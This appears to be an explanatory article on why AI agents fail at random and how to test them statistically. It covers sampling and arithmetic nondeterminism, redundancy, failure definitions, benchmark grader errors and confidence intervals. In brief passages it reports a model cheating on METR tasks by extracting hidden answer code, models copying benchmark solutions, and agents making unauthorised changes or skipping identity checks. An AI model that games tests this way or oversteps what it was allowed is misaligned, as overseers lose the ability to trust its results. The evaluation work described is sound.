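# Making AI agents reliable when they fail at random, and testing them statistically

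## How and why AI agents fail at random

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, using tools and acting on the results. A language model by itself only continues text, so it needs ordinary software around it to work as an agent. That software gives the model the task and a list of tools, carries out the action in the model's output (such as a database query or a file edit), appends the result to the text, and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the software stops the loop. A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task.

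An AI agent can get different results on two runs of the same task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a set of test tasks in business software, the software starts every run from an identical state, yet one model's scores on a single task ranged from 0.000 to 0.679. On a task about expense claims, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another. Conventional software testing offers little help here. It deals mainly with programs that do the same thing every time, as Mohammadi, Li and colleagues note in *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025).

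Engineers in other fields have long built dependable machines from parts that sometimes fail, and people who build AI agents now borrow their methods, such as running several copies, taking a vote, checking the output, and trying again. How well these methods work for agents depends on why agents fail, and above all on whether they fail in similar ways to the parts engineers designed the methods for.

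### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the probability spreads over the candidates. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and the model moves on to the next. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through an invented case of a customer-support agent with a refund dispute. Four actions compete, each standing for one token, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

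| Action | Probability at temperature 0.5 | At temperature 1 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask a question | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At temperature 1, more than a third of runs would begin with something other than looking up the order, and about one in fifty would begin by turning the customer down. A different token often changes only the wording of a chatbot's reply, but it can make an agent take a different action, which brings back a different result and changes everything the model reads from then on.

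Two runs of the same agent on the same task can diverge within a few tokens. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software problems from GitHub with automated tests for the solutions. For one of their agents, at its usual temperature of 1.0, the median position at which two runs of a task first differed was the fifth token.

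Runs still diverge when the temperature is set to zero, even though the software then always takes the token with the highest score, so the same input should give the same output. In the same experiments, temperature zero moved the median point of divergence from token 5 to token 56. Bjarnason and colleagues show two temperature-zero runs that shared their first 93 tokens, after which one began to search for a particular piece of code and the other to look through the source more generally. The first run searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and broke the program, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

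A model's output can vary even at temperature zero because of rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can change the sum. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model adds up a huge number of values at each step, in an order that depends on how the chip divides the work. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change that order. In 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, traced most of the variation at temperature zero to changes in batch size, which varies with the load on the server (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to a forum summary of the company's post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different outputs in its test, and only one after the engineers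 made the arithmetic independent of batch size.

Tiny differences matter because the top two tokens are sometimes almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the model assigned "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, while on another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Across twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size, all at temperature zero, a small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points. When the researchers stored and computed the numbers at 32-bit precision instead of 16-bit, the standard deviation fell to zero. Nine points is fewer than three of the contest's 30 problems, but a difference that small could easily change which of two models scores higher in a published comparison.

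Strictly speaking, these random failures have deterministic causes. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran small models twice with one request at a time, then with requests in batches. The two single-request runs never differed. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave exactly the same statistics as one another, which suggests that the arithmetic follows a few fixed paths. In one test of 32,640 steps, batching changed the top token 62 times, always where the two leading scores were within 0.05 of each other. Few steps are that close, but an answer has many steps. On school mathematics problems, 53.8% of one model's answers differed somewhere between a batch of one and a batch of 32. The person who sends the request cannot see or choose the path, so the effect is random for their purposes. Ordinary sampling is also deterministic, because its draws come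 from a pseudo-random number generator, and anyone who controls the generator's starting value, the model and the arithmetic can repeat them exactly.

Serving software can make a model's answers exactly repeatable, but it then runs more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for software that removes the batch effect, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines' first version. Such fixes do not carry over from one chip architecture to another, a problem that *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) aims to solve. Answers can also differ because of caching, in which a server reuses earlier computation for text it has already processed. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates this effect by sending every request alone, so that batching cannot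 interfere. Customers of a hosted model control hardly any of this. Some cannot even set the temperature to zero. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model ignores the temperature setting.

Users may also gain little from an agent that repeats itself exactly, because it will fail every time on the tasks where its one fixed path goes wrong. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one agent solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at zero, while another did about equally well at both.

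Conditions outside the model vary too. A web page changes, a database gains a row, or a tool times out. Hydari and Iqbal point out that setting a random seed can't prevent these changes, so a tester has to record the tools' responses and play them back. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) also lists ambiguous task descriptions and the rules for retries and timeouts as sources of variation. Users word the same request in many ways and answer the agent's questions differently. A tester can hold most of these conditions fixed, but they all vary in actual use.

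### Random and systematic failures

A random failure occurs in some runs of a task but not in others under the same conditions, while a systematic failure occurs in every run or nearly every run. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of their runs on a hundred tasks. One fails the same twenty tasks every time, and the other fails each task in one run out of five. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an accuracy score does not distinguish such agents. Retrying never helps the first agent, but its owner can learn which tasks not to give it. The second agent can fail any task, but a single retry would fix four out of five failures if someone noticed them.

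Real agents fail systematically on some tasks and at random on others. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each task ten times. Their figures imply that, in sets of five runs, DeepSWE-preview, a coding model with 32 billion parameters, solved 15.5% of tasks every time, 47.1% never, and 37.4% only some of the time. For the larger Devstral-2, the mixed group was 27.1%. The difference between systematic and random failure is one of degree, and five failures in a row do not prove that a failure is systematic. An agent that succeeds on a task one time in ten will still fail five times in a row 59% of the time.

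Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability, which they define to include consistency between runs, had improved only slightly while accuracy rose quickly. Devstral-2's smaller mixed group therefore may not mean that better models will solve the problem.

Safety engineers similarly distinguish random hardware faults from design faults. A random hardware fault occurs unpredictably, as when a component burns out or a stray particle flips a bit in memory, and the identical component beside it usually keeps working. A design fault is a mistake in the drawings or the code, so every copy has it. Conventional software has only design faults, because code does not wear out.

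Agents fit this scheme badly. A language model doesn't wear out either, and every copy contains the same numbers, so its weaknesses are built in, like design faults. But the outcome varies from run to run, as if a part had failed. The closest hardware equivalent is a transient fault, after which the component works normally again. Gács (1986) justifies modeling transient failures in reliable computation partly on the ground that the work will also apply to permanent ones. Retrying, at least, does not carry over, because a permanent fault is still there on the next attempt.

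### Failure probability and independence

An agent's failure probability on a task is the share of runs that would fail if it repeated the task indefinitely under the same conditions. Two failures are independent if one does not change the probability of the other. Multiplying their probabilities gives the probability that both happen only if they are independent.

Suppose a traveller with an early flight sets two alarm clocks, each of which fails to ring one morning in 50. If the failures are independent, both clocks fail on one morning in 2,500 (1/50 × 1/50). Now suppose both run on mains power, and a quarter of each clock's failures come from power cuts, which happen one morning in 200 and silence both. The traveller now oversleeps about one morning in 190, thirteen times as often. Testing either clock alone would not reveal the difference, because each still fails one morning in 50. A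 third clock on the same socket would hardly help.

### The engineering ancestry

*Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a series of lectures that the mathematician John von Neumann gave at the California Institute of Technology in 1952 (published in 1956), considers a circuit in which every part sometimes gives the wrong output. Von Neumann's solution was to carry each signal on a bundle of wires instead of one, and to place gates along the way that pull the bundle back towards its majority value. With enough redundancy, the probability of error approaches zero (Leverentz and Thomas, 2018, *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms*). The parts still have to be fairly good to begin with. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy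 with his findings because they required better neurons than he could expect in a real brain.

Engineers adopted a simpler form of the idea called triple modular redundancy, in which three copies do the same work and the majority answer is used, so one faulty copy does no harm. The computer that guided the Saturn V rocket worked this way. But three copies of one program share its mistakes, so in the late 1970s Algirdas Avižienis and Liming Chen proposed N-version programming, which means running several separately written programs for one specification and voting on their outputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson later tested whether such programs fail independently, with discouraging results. Statistical testing of software does not use redundancy. The tester draws cases at random in proportion to the operational profile (how often each kind of task occurs in actual use) and estimates the failure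 rate from the number of failures. This method suits agents well because it requires no knowledge of how the program works inside.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) connected this tradition directly to language models in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, where they split a puzzle into more than a million single moves and took a vote on each one.

### Four assumptions

The inherited methods rely on different combinations of four assumptions: copies fail independently, the failure rate stays the same between test and use, failures can be recognised, and the voter or check is more reliable than the parts it guards.

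The assumption that runs fail independently is the most obviously fragile. Several runs of one model draw their tokens separately but share everything else, including the weights, the instructions and usually the tools, so a misleading instruction affects every run. Meyerson and colleagues say their voting method needs a weaker condition, which is that at each step the right answer is likely and no single wrong answer is more likely. They also discard outputs that look malformed, because they suspect that errors in such outputs are correlated.

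In von Neumann's model, as Gács describes it, each component has a constant failure rate, which is a natural assumption for a logic gate. An agent's failure rate may change when its provider replaces the model or its users bring new kinds of task. The model's arithmetic can also vary with the length of the text. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batches of 16 changed a small model's scores at 54.3% of steps when the text was 384 tokens long but at none when it was 512, so a tester who used only the longer text would have reported perfect repeatability.

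Some failures are easy to recognise, such as the coding run that put its change in the wrong place and left broken syntax, which any Python interpreter rejects. Hydari and Iqbal give a harder case, in which one run of an agent queries a database for customers whose status is "active" and another run queries it for those whose status is "active" or "pending". Both queries run without errors and return plausible lists, so only somebody who knows what the task required can tell which is wrong.

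A hardware voter has only a handful of gates, so it is easy to make it more reliable than the computer it protects. Von Neumann's design works even though its voting gates fail like all the others, but it needs a great deal of redundancy. For agents, the difficulty of making a reliable voter depends on the output. Meyerson and colleagues could count votes with a trivial program because it only had to check whether moves in their puzzle matched exactly. Two repairs to the same code, however, may both be correct and differ on every line. For outputs that need not match exactly, Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge whether two answers mean the same, but that model is subject to the same kinds of error as the agents whose votes it counts.

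## Defining failure and setting a target

Suppose a retailer's AI agent handles 10,000 refund requests a day and fails on 1% of them. That makes 100 failures a day, but the retailer needs more than that number to decide whether to keep the agent running. Some failures may be unnecessary handoffs to a human, and others may be refunds paid to the wrong person. Before testing the agent, the retailer has to decide what one task is, which outcomes count as failures, how bad each kind of failure is, who or what grades the runs, which mix of requests to test, and what failure rate it can tolerate.

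Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not yet fit agents in general, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, which tasks an agent will meet, or under what conditions it will work. A retailer that uses one agent for one job can settle most of these questions for its own case.

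### What counts as a task and as a failure

The failure rate depends on whether we count single messages or whole cases. If a "request" is one customer message and a typical case takes five, then 10,000 requests make up 2,000 cases, and 100 failed messages, or 1%, could affect 5% of cases. A customer who is wrongly refused, writes again and gets the money could count as one failure and one success, or as one slow success. The whole case is probably the better unit for the retailer, because customers care whether they get their refund.

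The simplest way to define success is by the final result. In τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, a run succeeds if the database ends in the expected state. This definition misses bad advice, which changes nothing in a database. Rabanser and colleagues recount how Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, although the airline's policy ruled this out. A tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages.

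An agent can also do what the user asked but make unauthorised changes as well. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents 201 tasks that test for this. In one, the user asks the agent to move a review to 11 a.m., and the agent fails if it sends unsolicited invitations to the external partners on the guest list. Other runs break a rule without doing any harm. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that skips the identity check because the caller has already given a booking number. They count this as a violation even though the caller owns the account, because an impostor who guessed a booking number could get in the same way.

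Hand-offs to a human need their own category, separate from success and failure. Counting them as successes would give a score of 100% to an agent that hands over every case, and counting them as failures would penalize an agent for handing over cases it should not handle.

### Severity and the tolerable rate

Suppose the retailer sorts its 100 daily failures by kind and estimates what each one costs (the figures are invented):

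| Kind of failure | Failures per day | Cost of each, in dollars | Cost per day, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless hand-off to a human | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Valid refund refused | 25 | 20 | 500 |
| Wrong amount refunded | 4 | 100 | 400 |
| Refund paid to the wrong person | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Misdirected refunds make up one failure in a hundred but cause 80% of the cost. Halving them would save 2,500 dollars a day, though the failure rate would fall only from 1% to 0.995%. Halving the needless hand-offs would bring the rate down to 0.65% but save only 175 dollars a day.

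The retailer therefore needs a separate target for each level of severity. It might accept 70 needless hand-offs a day but only one misdirected refund a year, which is one in 3.65 million requests. Aviation certification likewise sorts hazards into classes from minor to catastrophic and sets stricter targets for more severe classes, with a goal of at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

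Actions that change something should have the strictest targets. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu et al., 2025) compared successful and failed runs on τ-bench and found that each additional wrong action of this type cut the odds of success by up to 92% on the airline tasks. At that rate, one such error would lower an 80% chance of success to about 24%.

Published severity scales can't replace an operator's own estimates. *SQBench* (2026), a set of 220 workplace tasks, weights deception, such as fabricated evidence, at 1.0 and work that nobody can audit at 0.2. Rabanser and colleagues weight low, medium and high severity at 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so their worst violation counts four times as much as their mildest, compared with a thousand times as much in the retailer's table.

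### The operational profile

An agent's failure rate also depends on the operational profile, or mix of tasks. Suppose 95% of refund requests are simple and the agent fails on 0.5% of them, while the other 5% are disputes, on which it fails 10.5% of the time. The overall failure rate is then

$$0.95 \times 0.5\% + 0.05 \times 10.5\% = 1.0\%$$

The same agent would fail 5.5% of the tasks in a test set where half are disputes, but that rate does not predict the retailer's 100 failures a day. If disputes rose to 15% of requests after Christmas, the retailer's failure rate would double to 2% without any change in the agent. A tester who records the failure rate for each kind of request can recalculate the overall rate when the mix shifts.

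The profile also includes how people behave. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked at 13 τ-bench tasks in which the simulated customer presses for an exception to the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored similarly on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. The better model for a company depends on how often its customers press for exceptions, which it may have to guess before launch.

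### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton, tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They surveyed fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing and found four recurring concerns, which they turned into twelve metrics, each with a score from 0 to 1:

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
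| Consistency | Mix of actions | Whether runs use the same types of action equally often |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether runs take their actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How little cost, time and similar quantities vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and tool interfaces change, relative to normal |
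| Robustness | Prompts | Accuracy on reworded instructions, relative to normal |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | How close confidence comes to the actual outcome, by squared error |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
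| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when it does break one |

The researchers tested the 15 models, which came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on two sets of tasks. The first was 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. The second was 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that had passed an earlier audit. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The researchers also used GPT-4o to reword each task in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. They changed the format of the tools' data and injected faults such as timeouts into tool calls with a probability of 0.2. Each agent rated its own confidence after finishing, and the researchers used GPT-4o to search the logs for rule violations.

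Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score. They report safety separately because an average could hide catastrophic harm that an agent does 1% of the time if it behaves well the other 99%.

The slight gain in reliability came mainly from τ-bench, with barely any on GAIA. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the study's results, the agents' accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but their overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

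Some dimensions improved more than others. Calibration improved clearly, and recent models broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. The most accurate agent on the tracker scores 0.54 for discrimination, where 0.5 is no better than chance, so its confidence is almost no help in identifying which tasks it has failed. Consistency improved little, and small models were often as consistent as large ones, or more so. This is partly because an agent that repeatedly fails the same task counts as consistent. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, close to the most accurate agent's 0.85.

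Most agents coped well with faults and changed formats, but rewording the instructions hurt some of them considerably. But the fault test may have been too easy. In the pseudocode Rabanser and colleagues published, the software around each tool automatically retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, so an agent would see a failure in only about 2% of its calls. Many models also scored close to the maximum on robustness, which makes up a third of the overall score, so that third had little room to rise.

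The researchers acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks, with a single set of surrounding software for each, that they relied on an AI judge to assess safety, and that their choice of metrics is partly subjective. They also acknowledge that temperature zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan add that reliability is improving more slowly than accuracy, but not necessarily slowly. A straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in three years. They doubt that progress will be linear, because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

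The newest models on the tracker are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all from April and May 2026. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. The tracker does not cover Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the finding of slow progress may or may not hold for later models.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability is worth measuring separately unless agents are perfectly accurate, which current agents are far from being on realistic tasks. An agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent, but when agents do fail, random failures are harder to guard against than systematic ones. In their post, they estimate that unpredictability would stop mattering for autonomous, high-stakes work at an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%. For the refund agent, that means somewhere between ten failures a day and one every ten days. Their argument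 is convincing for such work, but a retailer whose agent failed only by making needless hand-offs might be content with 99%.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human would need, that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, which in METR's definition means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. On one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

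| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Estimates from the same runs differ by a factor of more than 20, and METR considers none of them robust. Discarding the disputed runs left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

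METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure. This also suits an operator, because a refund agent that marks a case as "resolved" without paying the customer has not done its job, even if it would pass a test that checks only the case status. However, the rule may understate a model's ability, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat.

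### Grader errors

Even a good definition of failure needs a grader that applies it correctly. Let $f$ be the agent's true failure rate, $m$ the share of failures that the grader misses, and $w$ the share of successes that it wrongly marks as failures. The test will then show a failure rate of

$$f(1-m) + (1-f)w$$

Suppose the refund agent fails 1% of the time, and the grader misses 30% of failures and wrongly fails 2% of successes. The measured failure rate is 0.7% + 1.98%, or about 2.7%, and roughly three quarters of the recorded failures are the grader's mistakes. Even a perfect agent would appear to fail 2% of the time, so measuring a more reliable agent requires a more accurate grader.

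Many published benchmarks fall well short of this. Cuadron and colleagues found faults in 24 of the 50 original τ-bench airline tasks, so the Princeton study used only the other 26. Kirgis and colleagues separately found 25 faulty tasks. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's own policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. When these 25 tasks were removed, the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five runs (pass^5) rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. That is about ten tasks both before and after the removal, so agents had almost never passed a faulty task five times in a row. When the answer key is wrong, every correct run is marked as a failure, and the agent appears to fail systematically.

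Grader errors distort other measurements as well. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration was noticeably better on the 26 tasks than on the full set, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

Auditors also disagree. The two τ-bench audits agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, and five of the 26 tasks in the Princeton study are among those that Kirgis and colleagues consider faulty. AI reviewers were less discriminating. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 12 that the human auditors considered sound. This matters because many tests depend on AI graders. *SQBench*, for example, uses one for at least part of the score on 107 of its 220 tasks.

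Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that nearly every agent failed and told the AI reviewers to skip runs that had passed, so their audit was unlikely to find bad runs that the grader had accepted. Such runs exist, because an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench tasks, according to ddkang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*. *Veritas* (2026) describes the same weakness in the later τ²-bench. In 24 of its airline tasks, the correct solution leaves the database unchanged, so the grader cannot distinguish a correct run from one in which the agent did nothing.

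Coding benchmarks have similar problems. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified and, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher had found 200 broken tasks, and experienced software engineers had found 249. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, some instructions left out requirements or were misleading, and some tests checked too little, so incomplete solutions passed. Both groups examined only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so neither count includes broken tasks that the filter missed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audits the whole set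 and classes 15–24% of the tasks as unsolvable, a narrower category than OpenAI's "broken".

The best model nevertheless passed 80.3% of the tasks. If only about 70% are sound, the broken tasks it passed must make up at least a tenth of the set. Tests that check too little could explain some of these passes, and copying could explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Princeton found a comparable leak in its own GAIA set-up, where agents could access a file containing the answers. The same set-up lacked a component for reading spreadsheets, so agents failed every spreadsheet task whatever their ability.

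Test designers can catch many of these errors before they use a benchmark. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) reviewed all 580 of its tasks by hand and found that 101 needed correction. A person also attempted some of the tasks that every model had failed in every trial, to check that they could be solved. An operator should recheck successes as well as failures. In the refund example, the grader misses 30 failures a day among some 9,700 recorded successes, so a person who rechecked 300 of those successes would expect to find about one missed failure.

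## Estimating a success rate from repeated runs

Suppose the retailer draws 100 refund requests at random from last month's records, runs an early version of its agent once on each, and finds that 90 runs succeed. The estimated success rate is 90%, but another 100 requests might have given 86% or 93%. The uncertainty in this estimate depends on the number of runs and on how many different tasks they cover.

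### One run of each task

If every run has the same chance $p$ of success and the runs are independent, the number of successes $X$ in $n$ runs follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(X = x) = \binom{n}{x} p^x (1-p)^{n-x}$$

If the retailer draws each request at random and runs it once, $p$ is the agent's average success rate over all such requests, even if some are harder than others. The observed share of successes then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is 3 percentage points for a true rate of 90% and 100 runs.

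A confidence interval is a range calculated from test results, using a method whose ranges would contain the true rate in a chosen share of repeated tests, usually 95%. The textbook method takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 times the estimated standard deviation of that rate. For 90 successes in 100 runs, this gives 84.1% to 95.9%. The method relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. The approximation is poor with few runs or a rate near 100%. For 19 successes in 20 runs, the interval extends to 105%, and for 20 successes in 20 runs, it has zero width.

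Wilson's interval avoids these problems. It contains every true rate $p$ for which the observed rate $\hat{p}$ lies within $z = 1.96$ standard deviations, where the standard deviation is the one that $p$ itself implies. Solving for $p$ gives the two limits:

$$\frac{2n\hat{p} + z^2 \pm z\sqrt{z^2 + 4n\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}}{2(n + z^2)}$$

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. If an agent succeeds in 90 runs, the lower limit of its 95% interval is the success rate at which 90 or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the success rate at which 90 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

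| Result | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 84.1% to 95.9% | 82.6% to 94.5% | 82.4% to 95.1% |
| 19 of 20 | 85.4% to 104.6% | 76.4% to 99.1% | 75.1% to 99.9% |

The Wilson interval extends further below 90% than above it, because results vary more when the true rate is 83% than when it is 94%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulated results to test methods of calculating an interval for a success rate. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, generated 200 sets of results from each at sample sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100, and counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate. With 100 results, 95% intervals from the textbook method, which is based on the central limit theorem (CLT), contained it only 92.5% of the time. Wilson's interval and a simple Bayesian interval contained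 it about as often as they should, even in small samples, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. The paper recommends either Wilson's interval or the Bayesian one. A retailer that must not overstate its agent's reliability might still prefer Clopper-Pearson, because its 95% intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time whatever that rate is, whereas Wilson's can fall short at some rates.

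By contrast, Miller (2024) recommends the textbook method in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. His argument assumes a large number of questions, and the choice of method hardly matters for the thousands in a typical mathematics test. But he also applies the method to a coding test with 164 questions, and agent benchmarks are often smaller still. Bowyer and colleagues have the stronger argument for tests this small, and Wilson's formula is no harder to use.

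### Repeats of a task are not new tasks

All of these intervals assume independent runs, but testers often run a small set of tasks several times each. If the retailer had run 20 requests five times each and seen 90 successes, Wilson's formula would again give 82.6% to 94.5%, but here the interval would be much too narrow. If the agent can't handle a disputed delivery, all five runs of that request fail, and the last four add little information. In an extreme case, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) ran coding agents 52 times per configuration on a single task. Testers can use such runs to measure very precisely how much results vary on that task, but not to estimate the success rate on other tasks.

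The within-task correlation $r$ measures how alike the runs of one task are:

$$r = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between tasks, which comes from some being harder than others, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance between runs of the same task. If $r$ is 1, all runs of a task agree. If $r$ is 0, every task has the same success rate, and a repeat is as informative as a new task. For $n$ runs in total, with $m$ runs per task, the effective sample size is

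$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

This is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information. Survey statisticians developed the formula for polls that interview people in groups, such as several residents of one village. They call the denominator the design effect.

With 20 tasks, five runs each and $r = 0.6$, the retailer's 100 runs count as 100/3.4, or about 29 observations. Using 29 instead of 100 in Wilson's formula gives a rough interval of 74% to 97%, almost twice as wide. More runs per task would barely narrow the interval, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of tasks divided by $r$, which is about 33 here.

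*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* measured $r$ for two OpenAI models with web search, running each GAIA question 64 times. On the two easier levels, $r$ was between 0.56 and 0.66 for GPT-4o and between 0.74 and 0.77 for GPT-5. On the hardest level, it was 0.30 for GPT-4o, which answered only 6.6% of those questions correctly, and 0.63 for GPT-5. GPT-5, the newer model, was more consistent, so repeated runs of it are less informative. Across this range of $r$, 20 tasks run five times would count as 24 to 45 independent observations.

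A tester can get a valid error estimate without knowing $r$. Miller recommends averaging the runs of each task into one score and treating those scores as the data. The standard error of the overall rate (the standard deviation of the estimate) is then the standard deviation of the task scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses this approach to compare two set-ups of an agent. In a single run of five tasks, one set-up led by 0.054 on average, but all of that lead came from one task, where it was ahead by 0.3. With three runs of each task under each set-up, the paper still counts only five observations, one per task.

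*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* is inconsistent on this point. Its formula for confidence intervals divides by the total number of runs, as if all were independent, which Miller warns against. In the retailer's case, this would make the standard error too small by a factor of 1.8. Later, the paper correctly recommends using task averages, because pooling runs violates independence.

Different tasks can overlap too. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small model on school mathematics problems, with many variants of each template. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they were ten variants each of ten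 templates. In the second case, intervals calculated without accounting for the templates contained the true score only about half the time. A retailer that makes 100 test requests by rewording ten real complaints would have a similar problem.

In Qiu's experiment, the design effect formula predicted that the standard deviation would grow by a factor of 2.8, but it grew by about 3.5. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates, but there were so few that a draw of 100 included a large share of them, which made the score on 100 templates unusually stable. Overlap matters less in SWE-bench Verified, where the tasks come from 12 software projects. Forty tasks from two projects gave an estimate about as precise as 26 tasks drawn at random.

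### More tasks or more repeats

For a fixed number of runs, it is always better to cover more tasks. The table divides 100 runs in different ways, assuming a success rate of 90% and $r = 0.6$:

| Tasks | Runs of each | Effective sample size | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 2 | 62.5 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 29.4 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 15.6 | 7.6 |

The reason is that the variance of the estimated rate has two parts. With $t$ tasks and $m$ runs of each,

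$$\text{Var}(\hat{p}) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{t} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{tm}$$

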